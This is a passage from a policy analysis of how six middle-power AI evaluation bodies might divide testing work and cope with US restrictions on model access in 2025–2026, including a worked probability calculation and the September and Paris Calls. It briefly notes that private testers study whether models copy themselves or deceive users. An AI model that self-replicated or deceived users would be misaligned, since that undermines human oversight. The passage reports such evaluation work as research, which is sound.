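Each of the six bodies could concentrate on a few subjects and rely on other institutes for the rest, or try to cover everything. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry and should not cut themselves off from valuable partners. The argument is about whole economies, but evaluators face similar limits. Private testers already specialise. METR, for example, concentrates on whether models can copy themselves without human help, and Apollo Research on whether they deceive their users.

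Public institutes could divide the work according to what each already does. Singapore could lead on languages and business applications, France on measurement, Canada on research into new methods, and the AI Office on cases that need legal force. Suppose evaluators in Seoul find that a model's safeguards against weapons questions fail in Korean, and the developer ignores their finding. If the model is on sale in Europe, they could send their evidence to the AI Office, which could open an investigation.

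Schwab and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a country without such powers records serious AI incidents in the EU's categories and shares the records with the Office. They caution that the richer partner tends to set the agenda and the methods. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* outlines a Network with levels of membership, which could have the same problem. Core members would see most of the information but accept tighter limits on their activities than outer members. An outer member that specialised in languages might never get access to the models it most needed to test.

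Full-service institutes would depend less on one another and could repeat any of one another's tests. Funding them would be feasible, since six institutes at $26 million each would cost $156 million a year, less than twice UK AISI's annual funding. Staffing them would be harder, because with 20 experienced evaluators each, they would need 120. Developers would also have to deal with six more teams that wanted early access to every model.

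The record so far favours specialisation, provided that each institute keeps a small general team. A team of perhaps 15 or 20 people could rerun another institute's test, read the transcripts and explain the result to their own government. Complete specialisation would be risky, because if only one institute can run a certain kind of test, no other public evaluator can catch its mistakes. The most dangerous subjects therefore need at least two institutes that can work independently and share their results. For chemical and biological weapons, South Korea looks like the best candidate among the six, since its researchers already meet specialists from American weapons laboratories, but it would have to share its findings much more willingly than it has so far.

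## Whether several smaller institutes protect against a retreat by the largest states

If institutes specialise and rely on one another's tests, each loses more when a partner withdraws, and the largest partners are the hardest to replace. But having six more institutes could also protect against a withdrawal, since a policy change in Washington cannot close an office in Tokyo or Ottawa. How much protection they provide depends on what the larger state gives up.

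### Three kinds of retreat

A large state can cut its own institute's mandate or budget. Other institutes then get fewer results and less advice from it, but they can continue their own work.

A state can also leave shared work while its institute keeps testing at home. It might skip joint exercises or stop publishing its findings. The remaining members then have fewer results to compare with their own and fewer people to do the work. Other countries can make up for some of the loss by spending more, as they can after a budget cut.

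Finally, a state can restrict access to models built on its territory. Extra money for institutes elsewhere helps much less against this, because even an institute with 200 engineers can't test a model that the developer is barred from supplying. A government can restrict foreign access while giving its own testers more work. In 2026 the United States gave US CAISI a part in testing frontier models before deployment, and twice that year it kept foreigners from using or testing new American models.

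### The American record since 2025

In February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). Britain still went on to coordinate the Network, so refusing to sign such a declaration is a poor predictor of whether a country will cooperate on technical work.

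That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed US CAISI a narrower mandate. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes this mandate as writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The centre kept its measurement work but had little money for it, at most $10 million in 2026.

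The United States has taken an uneven part in the Network's shared work. It did not take part in the third joint exercise in July 2025, but in December US CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, to discuss good practice in automated evaluations. NIST said in February 2026 that the resulting consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. It also said that the American aims in the Network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States seems willing to take part where it can shape the standards.

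The United States has also signed general statements. In February 2026, it and China both joined the New Delhi summit's call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, which critics found too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). In May, the United States agreed to a G7 declaration that acknowledged "certain risks" from AI, CP24 (2026) reports.

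The restrictions on access came next. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Lutnick himself sent Anthropic the June directive barring foreign nationals from its newest models. The minister responsible for US CAISI thus also cut off the institute's foreign partners from those models. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had seen them. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that on 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

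The United States showed signs of renewed engagement in the autumn. The administration lifted its block on British testing on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Senior American and Chinese officials had agreed in September to hold further talks on AI safety, and the US Treasury Secretary took part in President Macron's meeting on AI security on 9 November. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, which gives it a chance to lead.

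These contacts ran through the White House and the Treasury, whose Secretary also promised Japan access to Mythos. They show that allies can still negotiate with Washington. They are weaker evidence of a lasting commitment to the Network, because the White House reversed its position on British testing within weeks and could do so again.

### What survives a withdrawal

The six bodies would keep their staff if the United States cut back, because their own governments and the EU pay them. A government that waited for an American retreat before setting up an institute would have no experienced team for a year or more, since Japan has found it hard to hire engineers even with plenty of money.

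Methods also remain usable after a country withdraws, including the ones it developed. The institutes that ran the hacking tests in July 2025 used US CAISI's version of the Cybench puzzles, though no Americans took part. Test sets such as AnswerCarefully and programs such as Moonshot never depended on the US government.

Legal powers are harder for another country to remove. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model on sale in Europe regardless of US CAISI's budget. Congress can't repeal this power, though American pressure might make the Commission reluctant to use it.

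Coalitions have also been fairly durable. The American institute first chaired the Network, Britain later took over as coordinator, and all ten members stayed. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination will be possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it. If that is right, a small institute may be worth keeping through years when it has little influence, because governments will need it once they are ready to act.

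Smaller institutes' ability to protect against such a retreat was partly tested in 2026, when US CAISI stopped publishing its reports on particular models. Other governments then needed another source of detailed, published tests of the newest systems. UK AISI published such tests for GPT-6 Astra, but none of the six bodies did. If the six survived a retreat, they would preserve legal powers, some testing skill and knowledge of languages, but they have yet to show that they can replace a larger institute's work on frontier models.

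### What all six depend on

The six bodies have different employers and budgets, but they all want to test the same few companies' models. If Anthropic decides that outside testing delays its launches too much, Singapore and France lose the chance to test Claude before release at the same time, so a second institute does not protect against that decision.

The US government can also overrule a developer that wants to cooperate. Most of the closed models that worried governments in 2026 came from American companies, so one order could affect all six bodies at once. Five American cloud companies also control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An institute that rents computing power from one of them may need American cooperation even to run a model from another country.

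The third dependence is on Britain, which coordinates the Network, supplies much of its software and publishes the most detailed results. British ministers want to extend this role. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after its evaluation of Mythos, and promised that at the institutes' next meeting, in July, Britain would publish advice on evaluating models. She also stressed that the plan should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

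Prime minister Andy Burnham has since asked UK AISI to develop international standards with industry, offered its expertise to other countries and set up a ministerial committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the news site El Balad. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan and said Canada was ready to work on it.

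Training from UK AISI could greatly help a small institute. But Britain has offered expertise, and access to the models depends on the American companies that own them. Kendall's reassurance to Washington also suggests limits on what Britain would do for its partners. If the White House objected to sharing a result with South Korea or France, UK AISI would have to weigh its partners' needs against its own access to the models.

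Dependence on Britain is nevertheless the easiest of the three to reduce. Inspect is free software, so copies would keep working if UK AISI closed, whereas nobody can copy a closed model. Another member could also take over coordination, as Britain did.

### A calculation of shared dependence

Suppose each of the six bodies has a 0.6 chance of surviving the next few years with a working technical team, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all six fail is 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, so the probability that at least one survives is about 0.996. That looks like excellent protection.

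Now suppose that all of them need the same permission from Washington to do useful work on frontier models, and that the chance of getting it is 0.5. The probability that at least one institute survives and has access falls to 0.5 × 0.996 = 0.498. Doubling the number of institutes to twelve would barely raise this probability, because it can never exceed 0.5. Raising the chance of permission to 0.8 would increase the overall probability to about 0.797.

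The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how, once a few institutes exist, improving their terms of access protects against a retreat by the largest states more than opening another institute does.

| Situation | Chance of some useful capacity |
|---|---|
| one institute that needs no permission | 0.600 |
| six institutes that need no permission | 0.996 |
| one institute that needs permission | 0.300 |
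| six institutes that need the same permission | 0.498 |
| the same six, if three can also test open-weight models without permission | 0.966 |

In the last case, any of the six can test closed models if they have permission, and the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.4⁶ = 0.996. Without permission, the world still has some capacity if at least one of the three open-weight testers survives, which has a probability of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The total probability is 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.966. This counts an open-weight test as equal to a test of a closed frontier model. If it is worth half as much, the expected value is 0.498 + 0.234 = 0.732.

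"At least one survives" is also a low standard. If covering the necessary languages and risks takes four institutes, the chance that enough survive is only 0.54 before anyone asks for permission and 0.27 afterwards. Governments also influence one another. If a large state persuades others that safety testing holds back growth, several may cut their institutes together, and the calculation above would be too optimistic.

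### Open-weight models as a fallback

The value of testing open-weight models depends on how far they trail closed ones. UK AISI's latest estimate is a lag of four to seven months. If that applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight model with similar abilities would have appeared between August and November. But the estimate may not fit such a large advance, and it is about hacking, so the gap in biology could be quite different.

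A delay of half a year is serious for anyone trying to influence a launch, but less so for studying misuse, because criminals can download open-weight models too. As soon as such a model becomes good at breaking into networks, people whom no company has vetted can use it to do so. An institute that tests the model promptly could still warn banks and hospitals in time to help.

The delay can even be useful. When UK AISI reports a new ability in a closed model, the six bodies could spend the next few months building a test for it and then run that test on each new open-weight release. Because each institute would have an identical copy of the model, they could compare results and find faults in one another's software.

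Open-weight testing also depends on a few companies. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two models behind UK AISI's estimate, came from Chinese developers, which could stop releasing their best models. Institutes would keep the copies they had downloaded, but those would become outdated. The largest models also need expensive servers, and an institute that rents them abroad is exposed to another government's decisions. A modest public computing cluster in its own country would remove much of that risk.

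As a fallback, open-weight testing would keep evaluators in practice and help governments learn which AI abilities are already widely available. It can't show how well ChatGPT's safeguards work in Korean, or what an unreleased American model can do.

### Leicht's criticism of the middle-power strategy

Some supporters of AI safety hope middle powers can both insure against a retreat and push the United States and China to develop AI more carefully. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the American think tank Carnegie, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that trying to push the two countries this way does not work and damages the people who pursue it.

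His main example is the EU AI Act. He accepts that its rules for general-purpose models are sounder than the rest of the Act and that the Code of Practice is an effective way to apply them. But if the EU asks a developer for something burdensome, he expects the developer to turn to the American government for help. He also doubts that the transparency the Act brings is worth much more than what California's SB 53 already requires. He is even more sceptical of calls at the UN for limits on AI, because the UN cannot compel a great power that refuses.

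Leicht thinks such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention. Officials could agree on technical requirements, and companies could get used to them before anyone made them a national issue. Now that governments treat AI as a source of wealth and military strength, he sees little chance of repeating this.

He also thinks the strategy has drawbacks. American opponents can portray safety as a foreign attempt to regulate their industry. At home, advocates lose influence when they ask a government worried about jobs and security to use its limited leverage on a global goal. He would rather advocates help middle powers prepare for AI that others build, by investing in defences against misuse and planning for the loss of income and jobs to American companies. He expects criminals to target rich middle powers early, because their populations have money and their governments may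 be slow to adopt defences.

Schwab and colleagues tested this case against the rules that twenty jurisdictions have adopted, and their findings partly support it. Almost every evaluation body they found lacks the power to act on its results, and they agree that middle powers acting alone can't write binding treaties for frontier developers. However, they think these states can develop the practical tools a treaty would need, such as shared categories for reporting incidents, and can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for a global agreement.

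They also describe a disagreement about how much influence the EU can have outside Europe. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra documents, so European rules change little elsewhere. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. If a developer has to retrain a model to meet them, keeping a less safe version for other markets may cost more than selling the safer one worldwide.

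Evaluators can also influence development without legal pressure. When UK AISI found vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI fixed them for users in every country. Leicht's objections to coercing foreign companies apply much less to finding faults that the companies want to repair. But evaluators need access early enough for their findings to matter, and the six bodies mostly don't have it.

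Another reply is that Leicht separates national interest from global safety too sharply. Anthonio Oladimeji, writing about Nigeria in an online discussion, argues that a policymaker who understands misuse and failures of oversight can both protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. Much of the six bodies' work similarly serves both purposes. A test of whether a chatbot leaks customers' data in Thai helps a local company first and may reveal a fault that matters elsewhere.

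Events since Leicht wrote have not settled the argument. The Commission began sending developers formal questions in August, which he might have considered unlikely, but it has not yet demanded access to a model. Trump's speech at the UN and the White House's request in September both fit Leicht's prediction about American sovereignty, and the request showed how quickly Washington could interrupt even Britain's testing. Leicht's criticism is strongest against the hope that the six bodies can compel access to frontier testing. It is a much weaker argument against having them, since a country that uses foreign AI needs people who can test it.

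### The September Call and the Paris Call

In autumn 2026 two groups of states called for independent testing without American support. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its first signatories were 20 countries and the EU. The table shows the positions of the governments behind the six bodies, and those of Britain and the United States.

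| Government | September Call | Paris Call (9 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | signed | signed |
| France | not among the first signatories | signed |
| EU | signed | not among the first signatories |
| Singapore | signed | not among the first signatories |
| Japan | not among the first signatories | attended the meeting without signing |
| South Korea | not among the first signatories | not among the first signatories |
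| UK | not among the first signatories | attended the meeting without signing |
| US | not among the first signatories | attended the meeting without signing |

Only Canada signed both, so neither declaration yet unites the six. Australia and Kenya, which also belong to the Network, signed the September text.

In that text, the leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluations. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that they want qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's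 abilities cross a threshold.

The September Call is not binding and does not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). No signatory appears to have committed money to it. Kenya's institute, for example, has a statement that it should have access to trusted evaluation, but no accompanying budget or model.

The Paris Call came out of Macron's meeting on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, and four other organisations, including LawZero and SaferAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it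 do?* also lists Japan as a supporter, but Japan is not on the Canadian list and its government said it was still considering its response. Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not sign, according to BetaKit.

Its promises on evaluation are more specific than those made in September. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments, developers and researchers will draw on the Network's work to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework will focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control, the subjects on which the six bodies have published least. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to help qualified independent experts evaluate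 their models.

A public repository would improve the protection that smaller institutes offer, because results already in it would remain available if a large state stopped publishing. It would also help a small institute see which tests others had run. But the developers' promise doesn't specify who counts as qualified or when the experts get access, so a company could perhaps satisfy it with a private firm. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation, so public institutes already have competition for this role.

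The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties when it announced the statement, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The statement also seems to have no budget for the repository, the evaluators or their computing power. The sums need not be large. If the six signatory states shared the $26 million a year that the Institute for Progress considered the minimum for the American centre, each would pay about $4.3 million.

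### Guaranteed access, pooled computing and shared staff

Guaranteed access would do the most to reduce the shared dependence. A useful agreement would give named institutes a fixed period to test a model before launch, provide a version without safeguards, and specify who may see the results and what happens if the developer's government intervenes. Government intervention is the hardest point to settle, because a developer can't promise to ignore an American export order. Any guarantee against such an order would have to come from the US government, for instance as an exemption for institutes that meet agreed security standards.

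In return, the six bodies could offer to find faults in languages that American testers don't cover, and to agree on one shared set of tests so that a developer doesn't face six requests. They could negotiate during Britain's G20 presidency and America's G7 presidency, both in 2027. But an administration can withdraw its own promises or its predecessor's, so even a signed exemption would only improve the odds.

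Several groups have proposed pooling computing power. In a plan presented in Paris Peace Forum (2025), Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal and several European research groups propose that countries combine computing, data and talent to develop advanced AI. In March 2026 Canada and Norway agreed to explore wider access to computing and possible cooperation on frontier models built around safety (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). Neither plan is mainly about testing.

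Leicht also wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models. In an interview with Tom Reed, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about 800 times the $156 million that six institutes would cost at $26 million each. The countries involved could guarantee their evaluators access to their own models, but would still need permission to test American models before release. The needs of an evaluation institute can't justify a project of that size, so the project would have to make sense economically.

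A shared computer for testing would be far cheaper. It would help mainly with open-weight models, because developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights. The members would need to agree on who goes first when they all want to run an important new model in the same week. They would also need to put the machine in a country whose government they all trust.

Sharing staff could start soonest. Britain and Canada are already exploring exchanges, according to the text of their renewed partnership published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Other members of the Network could send evaluators to London for a year or form a joint team for one kind of risk. Small institutes may be reluctant, since two engineers are a large share of their technical staff. Differences in pay and security clearance would also make sharing harder. A French or Korean evaluator in London might lack the clearance that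 a Canadian could have through Five Eyes.

Evaluators could lose access because of their nationality even after a clearance. The June directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so under a similar order a Japanese evaluator on loan to US CAISI could lose access to the model halfway through a test. The evaluator could still use skills gained on the exchange to work on open-weight models at home.

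Some researchers want an international body instead. CNA reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called in an October letter for one that would keep a register of serious incidents and set standards for containing models that can hack. They argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. A register could start among willing states, and Canada, the EU and Singapore have already asked the UN, in a signed text, to explore such an institution. Containment standards are harder to impose without the United States, where most of these models are built. Its president rejected international control of AI three weeks before the letter was published.
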